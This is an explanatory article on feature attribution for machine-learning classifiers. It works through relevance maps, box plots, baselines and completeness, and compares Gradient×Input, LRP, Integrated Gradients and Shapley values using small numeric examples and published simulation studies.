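# Feature attributions for single predictions and for whole test sets: how to read relevance maps and box plots of a classifier

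## What feature attribution is, for one prediction and for a data set

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a machine-learning model computes. An attribution method takes one input and one output of the model, and gives each part of the input a number that represents its share in that output. The parts of a photograph are usually its pixels, and the parts of a loan application are entries such as income or age. The number is called an attribution, contribution or relevance, among other names.

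Many models that analysts examine this way are classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. Each input is an instance, and each of its measured properties is a feature. A common teaching example uses penguins as instances, four body measurements as features and three species (Adelie, Chinstrap and Gentoo) as classes. A typical classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which sum to one. With two classes, a single logit is enough because the other can stay fixed at zero.

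Attribution methods for neural networks usually explain the logit, which is the class score before the final activation function converts it to a probability. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, describe this as the normal approach to classification, and their package for the statistics language R does this by default.

### Coefficient, contribution and summary

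The simplest classifier to take apart is one whose logit is a weighted sum of the features:

logit = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the feature values of one instance, b₁ to bₚ are the coefficients that the model learned in training, and b₀ is a constant. Suppose a lender uses such a model to predict whether an applicant will default. The feature x₁ is the number of payments the applicant missed last year, x₂ is monthly income in hundreds of euros, and the logit for the class "default" is 2 + 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂. Three invented applicants then look like this:

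| Applicant | Missed payments (x₁) | Income (x₂) | 0.9 · x₁ | −0.1 · x₂ | Logit | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 20 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 1 | 30 | +0.9 | −3.0 | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| Cleo | 5 | 40 | +4.5 | −4.0 | +2.5 | 0.92 |

The coefficient 0.9 is a property of the model, so reading it requires no data. One more missed payment adds 0.9 to the logit for any applicant.

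The contribution 0.9 · x₁ is a property of one prediction. It is 4.5 for Cleo and zero for Ana, although the coefficient is the same. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note that practitioners regularly inspect these products when debugging a linear model's predictions. Much of the work on attribution tries to find something comparable for nonlinear models.

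A summary of the contributions depends on both the model and the data. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the average contribution over the three applicants is 1.8 for missed payments and 3.0 for income. If an applicant with no missed payments took Cleo's place, the first average would drop to 0.3, even though the model would be the same. Analysts normally compute such summaries on a test set, which consists of instances held back from training, so the result depends on which instances are in that set.

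Coefficients alone are a poor basis for ranking features, because their size depends on the units. In the lender's model, ranking by coefficient size would put missed payments (0.9) far ahead of income (0.1). If income is measured in thousands of euros, its coefficient becomes −1 and income moves into first place, although every contribution in the table stays the same. Rousseeuw makes this point about linear models in general in *Visualizing Linear Prediction* (2024), and proposes a chart, the "grill plot", that shows each feature's term on a common scale together with its spread over the data.

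The word "global" is used in two senses. Koenen and Wright follow standard usage in calling the coefficients of a linear model "global" and the products "local". Many authors also call a summary over a data set "global", but such a summary differs from the coefficients in both meaning and value, as the table shows. The difference matters more for a neural network, which generally has no single coefficient per feature because the effect of a small change in one input can vary with all the others. Some methods use only the network's weights, but the one in Koenen and Wright's package has to ignore the constants and the nonlinear steps inside the network. Most people therefore present a summary of many local results as the network's global behaviour. The terms "instance-wise", for what concerns one input and its prediction, and "aggregate", for what an analyst computes from many instances, distinguish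 the two more reliably.

### Baseline and completeness

The product of coefficient and feature value implicitly compares each feature with zero. Zero is an ordinary number of missed payments, but almost nobody who applies for a loan has zero income, so it is not obvious why Ana's modest income should count heavily in her favour.

The baseline is the reference input against which a method measures contributions. Sundararajan and his co-authors justify using one by noting that when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The baseline represents the absence of the cause. For object recognition, they suggest a completely black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, lists other common choices, including the average of the data, a sample of training instances, and references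 designed for the type of data, such as a blurred copy of the image.

For the three applicants, the average is two missed payments and an income of 30. Measured from there, a contribution is the coefficient times the distance from the average:

| Applicant | Missed payments | Income | Sum | Logit minus baseline logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1.8 | +1.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Ben | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.1 − 0.8 = −0.9 |
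| Cleo | +2.7 | −1.0 | +1.7 | 2.5 − 0.8 = +1.7 |

Ana's income lowered her logit by 2.0 compared with an income of zero, but raises it by 1.0 compared with the average income. Both numbers are correct, each for its own baseline. The change of baseline also affects the summary for the data set. The average size of the contributions is still 1.8 for missed payments but has fallen from 3.0 to about 0.7 for income, so missed payments now rank above income, although the model and the data are the same.

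The last two columns agree in every row. This property, called completeness, means that the relevances of an instance add up to its score minus the score of the baseline. When the baseline is a set of inputs, the average score over the set replaces the single baseline score. Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive. They consider it particularly desirable when people use the score as a number, as in setting insurance premiums, and not merely to pick the top class.

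Completeness also holds for models that are far from linear. One of Koenen and Wright's examples is a neural network that predicts daily bicycle rentals. The network is not a classifier, but the arithmetic is the same. For the first day in the data, it predicts 2,994 rentals. With a sample of other days as the baseline, the relevances in bicycles are −1,219 for temperature, −854 for humidity, +501 for whether it is a working day, +109 for wind speed and +47 for whether it is a holiday. They sum to −1,416, which is the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline days. The day was cold, at about 8 °C against an average of 15 °C, so the large negative relevance for temperature makes sense.

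Not every method has this property, and some only approximate it. Completeness also does not guarantee that the individual shares are right, since many different sets of numbers have the same sum.

### The table behind the plots

A relevance map consists of the relevances of all features of one instance for one class. For tabular data, analysts draw it as a bar chart with one bar per feature. For images, they draw a heatmap that colours each pixel by its relevance, often red for positive and blue for negative.

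Relevance maps for many instances form a table with one row per instance and one column per feature. SLDS LMU's *Global SHAP*, a set of lecture slides from a statistics group in Munich, starts from this table and measures a feature's importance by averaging the absolute values in its column. A classifier with several classes has one table per class, because a feature can count towards one class and against another. For ten penguins with four measurements each and three possible species, innsight returns a 10 × 4 × 3 array.

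SHAP, a Python library for attributions based on Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players), arranges its results in the same order of instances, features and classes. Its documentation gives the completeness rule that, for any instance and class, the relevances of all features plus the average output equal the model's output.

The unit of that output is easy to overlook because it can't be read from the shape of the table. For a two-class model built with the XGBoost library, SHAP by default explains the log-odds, which is the logit of the two-class case. For a random forest from the scikit-learn library, it explains the probabilities of both classes. A relevance of 0.3 is therefore a shift of 0.3 on the logit scale for the XGBoost model and of 30 percentage points for the random forest.

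Each row explains one prediction, and each column shows how one feature's relevance varies over the data set. A column is usually drawn as a box plot. innsight relies on the plotting library ggplot2, whose documentation page *geom boxplot* describes how the plot is constructed. The line inside the box marks the median, the middle value when all values are sorted. The box runs from the first quartile to the third, so it spans the middle half of the values. A line called a whisker extends from each end of the box to the most distant value within one and a half box lengths of that end. Values beyond the whiskers appear as separate points, which ggplot2 calls "outlying".

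Suppose the lender has nine applicants, with 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6 missed payments. Measured from a baseline of zero, the contributions are 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 1.8, 1.8, 2.7 and 5.4. The median is 0.9 and the box runs from 0 to 1.8. The upper whisker can extend at most one and a half box lengths above the box, to 4.5, so it stops at 2.7, the largest value below that limit. The contribution of the applicant with six missed payments is drawn as a separate point at 5.4. There is no lower whisker, because no value lies below the box. The point at 5.4 is called outlying because it is far from the box, which does not mean that the value is a mistake. It belongs to the applicant whose missed payments raised the logit most.

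Each chart shows one class, with one box per feature side by side. An image would need thousands of boxes, so innsight draws a single heatmap of the median relevance of each pixel. The values can be plotted with or without their signs, and this choice changes what the boxes can show.

### Two questions a user may ask

People use these plots for two different needs. One is to understand a single prediction. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, and the answer has to concern that application. For Cleo, five missed payments outweighed an above-average income. Rousseeuw works through a case of this kind, an application that might be refused, using a German credit data set. Similarly, Sundararajan and his co-authors suggest that seeing which part of a scan contributed to a network's diagnosis could help a doctor judge the model's strengths and weaknesses.

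An auditor who has to approve the lender's model instead needs to know which features the classifier generally uses. If postcode received a large relevance in Cleo's case, that might be peculiar to Cleo's application or part of a pattern across thousands of applications. The auditor could learn much about how the lender treats its customers only if it were a pattern. The auditor therefore needs the columns of the table, preferably for a test set that resembles the lender's actual applicants.

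A feature's importance across a data set can differ from its importance for a single prediction. Koenen and Wright trained a small network on the penguin data and drew box plots of the relevances for the Adelie class over the whole test set, where bill length and bill depth were the most important features. Koenen and Wright also marked the values of one Adelie penguin on the same plot. Bill depth mattered less for this bird than the box would suggest, so explaining the bird's classification from the box plot alone would have overstated the role of bill depth.

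Feature attribution methods were made to explain single predictions. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), each number in an attribution measures how important a feature is "for a particular prediction", and the proposed method supports broader statements only by grouping instances with similar attributions. Still, researchers commonly use explanations of single predictions to make aggregate claims. XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to SHapley Additive exPlanations (SHAP)* presents SHAP as a method for individual samples but adds that the individual explanations can also be used for global interpretation. Medical researchers have averaged attribution maps over groups of patients with the same condition, and *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) cites this as a precedent for its own summaries of football shots.

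Combining the attributions for single predictions into a summary of a whole data set raises "critical challenges" because a local attribution is designed for a single decision, according to *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023), which deals with text classifiers. The paper gives the example of a word that occurs once in the whole collection and happens to matter there. If the analyst divides each word's total attribution by its number of occurrences, that word can rank near the top of a list meant to describe the classifier in general.

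## How the relevance of one prediction is computed

Each row of the relevance table comes from a separate calculation on one instance. Gradient×Input, layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are four common ways to do this calculation. A function with two features is enough to show how they differ:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The function f is a neural network with a single unit. The unit multiplies the features by its weights, 2 and 1, and adds a constant of −1, the bias. It then replaces any negative result with zero, which makes it a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In a classifier, f would be the logit of the class the analyst wants to explain.

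The instance to explain is (1, 1), where f is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The baseline is (0, 0), where the sum is −1, so f is 0. A method with the completeness property must assign the two features relevances that sum to 2.

### Gradient×Input

The gradient of a function with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. In a linear model, it is the coefficient. Gradient×Input multiplies it by the feature's value:

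Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

At (1, 1) the sum inside the maximum is positive, so f has slopes of 2 and 1, and the relevances are (2, 1). They add up to 3, but f is 2 because it also includes the bias of −1, which is not attributed to either feature.

Each relevance estimates how much the output would fall if the feature dropped to zero, assuming the slope stays what it is at x. In their paper on innsight, Koenen and Wright derive Gradient×Input from a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces the function with its tangent at x. The estimate is reliable only if the function is nearly straight between x and zero. It fails for an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so Gradient×Input gives the feature no relevance, even though setting it to zero would lower the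 output from 1 to 0.

Some analysts use the gradient without the multiplication. It shows where a small change would alter the output, not what produced the output. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a scooter. The gradient is large in parts of the empty street because motorbike-like shapes there would raise the "scooter" score. A method that divides up the score highlights the scooter itself.

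### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output, whose relevance is the score itself, and works back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them added to its sum. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zⱼ = Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the layer above, bⱼ is the bias of unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance that unit j has already received.

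In the example, the output's relevance and the sum z are both 2. The first feature added 2 to that sum, the second added 1 and the bias added −1. The features therefore receive relevances of (2, 1), and the bias absorbs the remaining −1. The relevances describe how the sums inside the network made up the score for this input.

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proved that LRP and Gradient×Input agree when all the network's nonlinear steps are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are. The output of an active hidden unit enters the LRP calculation twice, once as the denominator in its own layer and once as an input to the layer above, so it cancels. This leaves the feature's value multiplied by the weights on the way to the output, which is the gradient times the input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona,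 Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) confirmed the result for ReLU networks and showed that it does not hold for sigmoid units, which output 0.5 when their input is zero. With these units, the LRP relevances were concentrated on a few features and were no longer meaningful.

LRP software often adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, but this constant slightly distorts the result. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that the equivalent Gradient×Input computation involves no fraction, so it doesn't need the constant.

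All of this assumes that the denominator includes the bias. Some published versions of the rule leave it out. The two features then share the relevance of 2 in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives (1.33, 0.67). These values add up to 2 but differ from Gradient×Input. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as a complete method and equate it with Gradient×Input only for networks without biases. The proofs by Shrikumar and Ancona also cover networks with biases, but there the biases absorb part of the relevance. The two accounts are compatible once the treatment of the bias is clear, so anyone who reports LRP results should state how the bias was treated.

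LRP has many other rules. The α-β rule, for example, weights positive and negative contributions separately, and one common setting drops the negative ones.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids relying on the slope at a single point. It follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the instance x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

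Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α is the fraction of the way covered. In the example, the point at fraction α is (α, α), and the sum inside the maximum is 3α − 1. This sum is negative for the first third of the way, so f and its gradient are zero there. The gradient is (2, 1) for the remaining two thirds, so its average over the whole way is (1.33, 0.67). Each feature has moved by 1, so these averages are also the relevances. They add up to 2, which satisfies completeness. The bias, which previously appeared as a missing amount, now delays the point at which the unit becomes active and so lowers both relevances by a third.

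Each relevance is the feature's share of the change in output when all features move together from the baseline to their actual values. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors: the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. If either factor is close to zero, so is the relevance, which means that a feature whose value lies near the baseline gets almost no relevance, however strongly the model reacts to it.

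Software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. The straight line is a well-motivated choice but not the only possible one, since any path from the baseline to the instance gives relevances with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues justified it by arguing that no other single path always gives equal relevance to two features that play identical roles and have identical values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four sets of conditions that each single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods.

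DeepLIFT, a related method, needs only one backward pass. It replaces the gradient of each nonlinear step with the average slope between the baseline and the actual input. In the example, the unit's sum rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, so the average slope is 2/3 and the relevances are again (1.33, 0.67). Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually comes close to Integrated Gradients, except in networks that multiply internal signals together, where DeepLIFT loses completeness.

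Sundararajan and colleagues also object that DeepLIFT and LRP can assign different relevances to two networks that compute exactly the same function. Integrated Gradients can't have this problem because gradients depend only on the function. The objection also doesn't apply to basic LRP in ReLU networks if the bias is in the denominator, because the result then equals Gradient×Input.

### Shapley values

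To calculate Shapley values, one switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each switch. The change depends on which features have already switched, so one averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

The example has only two orders. If feature 1 goes first, the output rises from 0 to f(1, 0) = 1, and feature 2 then raises it to 2, so each feature gets 1. If feature 2 goes first, the output stays at f(0, 1) = 0, and feature 1 then raises it to 2, so feature 1 gets 2 and feature 2 gets 0. The averages are (1.5, 0.5), which again add up to 2.

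For p features, the general formula is

Rᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include feature i. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore the average change in the model's output when feature i switches from its baseline value to its actual value, if all features switch one at a time in random order.

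Each additional feature doubles the number of sets. Sarpong and Commey consider an exact calculation generally infeasible above about 20 features, although a special algorithm makes it feasible for decision trees. For other models, SHAP estimates the values, for example from a sample of the sets. It usually averages over a collection of data points as the baseline. Expected Gradients applies the same averaging to Integrated Gradients. SHAP also evaluates the model at mixtures such as (1, 0), which may not resemble any real instance.

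Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both complete and here they have the same baseline, yet they divide the 2 differently. The difference can be much larger, as Sundararajan and his co-authors, who invented Integrated Gradients, show with the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is always the smaller value along the straight line. Shapley values give each feature 0.5 because the output rises only once both features have switched from the baseline, whichever switches first. Sundararajan and his co-authors call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

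### Moving the baseline

Suppose the baseline changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) while the model and the instance stay the same. The output at the new baseline is f(1, 0) = 1, so only 1 remains to be divided between the features. Feature 1 has the same value in the baseline as in the instance. Integrated Gradients therefore multiplies its average gradient by a distance of zero, and in the Shapley calculation, switching it does not change the output. Feature 1 gets zero under both methods, and feature 2 gets the whole amount.

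| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Sum | Baseline (1, 0) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | (2, 1) | 3 | no adjustable baseline | – |
| Basic LRP, bias in the denominator | (2, 1) | 3 | no adjustable baseline | – |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.33, 0.67) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

With the second baseline, feature 1 has no relevance, although it has the larger weight and had the larger relevance in every method before. The relevances for the first baseline explain the difference between the actual output of 2 and the output of 0 that the model would give if both features were zero. Those for the second explain the difference between 2 and 1, the output if only feature 2 were zero. Gradient×Input and basic LRP always measure from zero, even where zero makes no sense for a feature.

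*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) suggests that an explicit baseline may have the advantage of making clear what question is being asked. For a weather model, the baseline might be the average state for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another run from the same set of forecasts, and each gives a different comparison. The paper also warns that when there are many variables, the average state is often one that never occurs in reality, and the model's output for it may be unreliable. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) adds that no rigorous theory determines the best baseline for an arbitrary input, and that a baseline that suits one image may fail on another.

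Much recent work therefore replaces the single baseline with many. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews these methods, which include averaging over samples from the data, constructing special sets of baselines, and giving some baselines more weight. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one baseline. It also makes the explanation of one instance depend on all the other instances.

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) regard this as a flaw. They simulated three groups of patients and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of the first group. In one data set, the outcome followed the same formula, X₁ + 0.2X₂, in every group. In the other, they changed the formula for the third group only. The prediction for the first patient and the model's behaviour around that patient were the same in both cases, but the SHAP value of X₁ increased and that of X₂ went from positive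 to negative. The same happened when they used the exact formulas instead of trained networks, which rules out a training error as the cause.

This is a good reason to avoid using SHAP to find out how a model responds to small changes in one patient's data. It does not show that the SHAP values were wrong, because they compare the patient with the whole population, and the model's predictions for part of that population had changed. In the same paper's benchmark of eight method variants on three data sets, a SHAP estimator had a better average rank with baselines from the data than with a baseline of zero (3.74 against 4.86, lower is better).

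*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) used 500 pictures from ImageNet, a standard image collection, to measure the effect of the baseline. Its score, DiffID, reflects how the network's output changes as pixels are inserted or deleted in order of relevance, and higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the picture. The score of the paper's own method, which follows a different path, varied by only 0.03.

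Deletion scores also need a baseline, because something has to replace the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves for a linear model that Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients are among the best possible methods in a deletion test if zeros replace the pixels. With random noise, other methods score better. The ImageNet scores are therefore good evidence that the baseline matters, but weaker evidence about which baseline is best.

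### Tests on data with known effects

Nobody knows the true contribution of each feature in real data, so it is hard to tell whether a relevance is right. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, got around this by simulating data. Their first example has four features:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

X₁ and X₂ follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, but X₁ has a mean of 0 and X₂ a mean of 2. X₃ lies anywhere between −1 and 2 with equal probability. X₄ is 1 in 40% of instances and 0 in the rest. Koenen and Wright trained a ReLU network on 2,000 instances and explained its predictions for 1,000 test instances. They sorted the methods into four groups according to what the relevance measures, and X₂ shows the differences most clearly:

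| Group | Examples | Relevances of X₂ over the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the input) | Close to 1 for every instance |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient×Input, basic LRP | Spread around 2 |
| Reference-based | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Spread around 2 with a baseline of zero, around 0 with the mean as baseline |
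| Shapley-based | Expected Gradients, DeepSHAP (DeepLIFT averaged over many baselines) | Spread around 0 |

X₂ has a coefficient of 1, so its gradient is 1 everywhere. With a baseline of zero, its relevance equals its value, which is 2 on average. Moving the baseline to the mean shifts the distribution of relevances down by 2 without changing its shape. The relevance of X₁ stays the same because its mean is already zero.

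A new baseline can reverse the order of the features for a single instance, as it can in the lender's summary. If X₁ is 1.5 and X₂ is 2.1, X₂ is the more relevant feature when measured from zero. Measured from the mean, X₂ has a relevance of only 0.1, much less than that of X₁. Koenen and Wright warn that someone could choose the baseline to make particular features look more relevant in a plot.

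X₃ and X₄ show how a mean baseline differs from an average over many baselines. The mean of X₄ is 0.4, a value that no instance has. The mean of X₃ is 0.5, and the square of that mean is 0.25, while the average of X₃² over the data is 1. The relevances of X₃ therefore centre on zero in the Shapley-based group but not when the mean is the baseline.

#### Do relevances follow the true effects?

Koenen and Wright then simulated outcomes as the sum of 12 effects. Depending on the run, each effect was a straight line, a line with kinks, a function with jumps, or a fixed amount for each category. For every feature, they calculated the correlation between its true effect and its relevance over 1,000 test instances, and repeated this with 200 simulated data sets and networks. The networks learned the nonlinear effects reasonably well. With standardised features, they explained 75% of the variance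 for lines with kinks and 60% for functions with jumps, compared with 47% and 23% for a linear model.

Plain gradients did badly, with correlations to the true effects that varied widely around zero for continuous features and were negative for some categorical ones. Gradient×Input and basic LRP did well on linear effects but were less accurate and less stable on nonlinear ones. The α-β rule was often little better than guessing. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the mean as baseline correlated strongly with the true effects throughout, as did the Shapley-based methods. In a further test with weak, medium and strong effects, the Shapley-based methods were generally the best at recovering the weak and medium ones.

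The results also depended on whether the features were standardised. Standardising a feature subtracts its mean, so a baseline of zero becomes the same as a baseline of the mean. Most methods agreed on standardised features. When the features kept their original scale, methods with a baseline of zero were less accurate for nonlinear effects. Setting the baseline to the mean fixed this in methods that allowed it.

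Attributions can correlate highly with the true effects and still have the wrong size, because shifting them by a constant or rescaling them doesn't change the correlation. If the model has learned the term X₃² perfectly, the gradient is 2X₃, so Gradient×Input gives 2X₃², which is twice the true effect in every instance. The correlation would still be perfect.

#### Do they identify the important features?

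The last test had 20 features, of which only 10 affected the outcome. For each instance, Koenen and Wright ranked the features by the absolute value of their relevance and counted how many of the top 10 were among the 10 that affected the outcome. Picking 10 features at random would find five of these on average. They repeated the test 500 times with training sets of different sizes.

This time plain gradients were among the best methods. For linear effects and categorical features, the gradient separated the two kinds of feature almost perfectly, even with little training data. SmoothGrad did the same except on categorical features. The Shapley-based methods were the most reliable alternative, and they outperformed the gradients when effects were nonlinear and there was plenty of training data. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the mean as baseline were clearly weaker here, although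 they had done almost as well as the Shapley-based methods in the correlation tests.

The correlation test compares one feature across instances. In a linear model, the true effect of the feature varies with its value, but the gradient is the same for all instances, so any variation in the gradient is noise. The importance test compares the features within a single instance, where the gradient is large for every feature that the model uses and close to zero for the rest, whatever values the features have.

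By contrast, when a method multiplies by the distance from a baseline, its relevances follow the true effect from instance to instance, but the relevance of an important feature approaches zero whenever its value is close to the baseline. For a normally distributed feature, about 8% of instances lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean. With ten such independent features, more than half of all instances have at least one feature that close to its mean. An unimportant feature with a slightly noisy relevance can then take that feature's place in the top 10.

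A feature with a large coefficient can therefore have almost no relevance in a particular instance, as with the exactly average income of Ben, the loan applicant. Koenen and Wright conclude that ranking relevances within one instance is not suitable for deciding which of two features is more important.

In Koenen and Wright's simulations, the features were independent of each other, and no feature changed the effect of another. The networks were small and had only dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. They predicted a number rather than a class. Koenen and Wright consider this last restriction negligible, since a classifier's logits are numbers too. The lack of correlated features and interactions is more serious, because both are known reasons for methods to give different results.

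### Why methods disagree

Researchers speak of a "disagreement problem" when several methods explain the same prediction differently. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) summarises the standard definition by Krishna and colleagues, which covers whether two explanations have the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. The paper adds that explanations from a single method can also disagree when its settings change. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

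Koenen and Wright found the same kind of disagreement on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending in the United States. But when they compared the methods feature by feature across all instances, the relevances correlated strongly for all methods except plain gradients. A change of baseline can produce this pattern. If each feature has a separate effect on the output, a new baseline adds the same amount to every value in that feature's column of the relevance table. The old and new columns are still perfectly correlated, but the order of features within a row can change completely. Koenen and Wright therefore attribute the disagreement mainly to different baselines.

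The choice of baseline explains a large part of the disagreement between methods, but not all of it. In the worked example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values used the same baseline and still gave (1.33, 0.67) and (1.5, 0.5). This is because the features interact. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 has no effect when x₁ is 0 but adds 1 when x₁ is 1, and the methods divide this joint effect differently. *GRANITE* (2026) names the treatment of interactions and of correlated features as the two main sources of disagreement. The simulations contained neither interactions nor correlated features. The paper proposes dividing the data into regions where these influences are small, so that the methods agree within each region.

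Interactions also limit what any method can achieve with one number per feature. In the worked example, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2, setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 1, and setting both to zero lowers it by 2. The relevances (2, 1) match the two separate changes, but they add up to 3 instead of 2. Any relevances that do add up to 2 miss at least one of the separate changes. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied, which include Gradient×Input, LRP and Integrated Gradients, can match all such changes unless the model behaves linearly, in which case they all give the same result. They saw this agreement in a shallow network that classified film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of the others.

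Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes disagreement between methods on one model from disagreement between models that make the same predictions. It cites earlier work in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave unstable results when researchers retrained the same type of network from a different random starting point. No choice of baseline removes this instability, because the networks have learned different functions.

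An analyst can learn about a model by comparing two attribution methods on it only if the other choices stay the same. Sarpong and Commey list these choices as the baseline, the path, the way of altering inputs, and the definition of the model's output when a feature is absent. If two explanations differ in any of these, their disagreement may reflect only that difference. An analyst who finds that SHAP and Gradient×Input rank a loan applicant's features differently should therefore first recompute both from the same baseline, for instance by standardising the data and using the mean as the baseline.

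## What positive and negative relevance for a class mean

Most attribution methods divide the logit of a class among the features. The usual reading of positive relevance as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it is therefore correct only for the logit. Users see probabilities, which softmax computes from all the logits, so a feature that raises the logit of a class can leave the probability of that class unchanged or even lower it.

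### Shared contributions change no probability

Suppose a classifier has logits f₁(x) to f_K(x) for K classes. Take any function g of the input and add it to every logit. The new probability of class k is

e^(fₖ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = (e^g · e^fₖ) / (e^g · Σⱼ e^fⱼ) = e^fₖ / Σⱼ e^fⱼ

The factor e^g cancels, so every probability stays the same for every input, but the relevance maps can look completely different. With Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, a feature's relevance for the sum of two functions is the sum of its relevances for each function. Each feature's relevance for every class therefore shifts by its relevance for g. If g is 5x₁, for example, Gradient×Input adds 5x₁ to the first feature's relevance for every class.

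This can mislead, for example in a model with three classes and two features. All logits start at zero. Feature A adds 2 to each logit. Feature B adds 1 to the logit of class 1, leaves that of class 2 unchanged, and subtracts 1 from that of class 3.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of A | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Contribution of B | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Logit | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
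| Probability without A | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability without B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the relevance map for class 1, A has twice the relevance of B, but removing A doesn't change any class's probability. Removing B makes all classes equally probable.

The sign of a relevance value can also be misleading. Suppose all three logits are equal, so each class has a probability of 0.33. A feature C then adds −1 to the logit of class 1 and −3 to each of the others. The relevance of C for class 1 is −1, which looks like evidence against the class. But C lowers the other two logits by more, so the probability of class 1 rises to e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 2e⁻³), or about 0.79.

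### Does this happen in real networks?

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, used this argument to show that the gradients of individual logits are "meaningless on their own". They then asked why the gradient maps of ordinary networks look sensible anyway. Their explanation starts by reading a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised density, which measures how typical an image is of the class. On this reading, adding the same function to all logits changes how typical the image is in general, without affecting the choice between classes.

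To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained an image classifier so that these implicit densities matched the real data more closely. The gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory, while a worse match had the opposite effect. With the closer match, accuracy on the 100-class test fell from 78.0% to 72.2%, so the closer match did not come from better classification. A heatmap that neatly outlines an object may therefore reflect what the network has learned about a class's appearance more than how it decides between classes.

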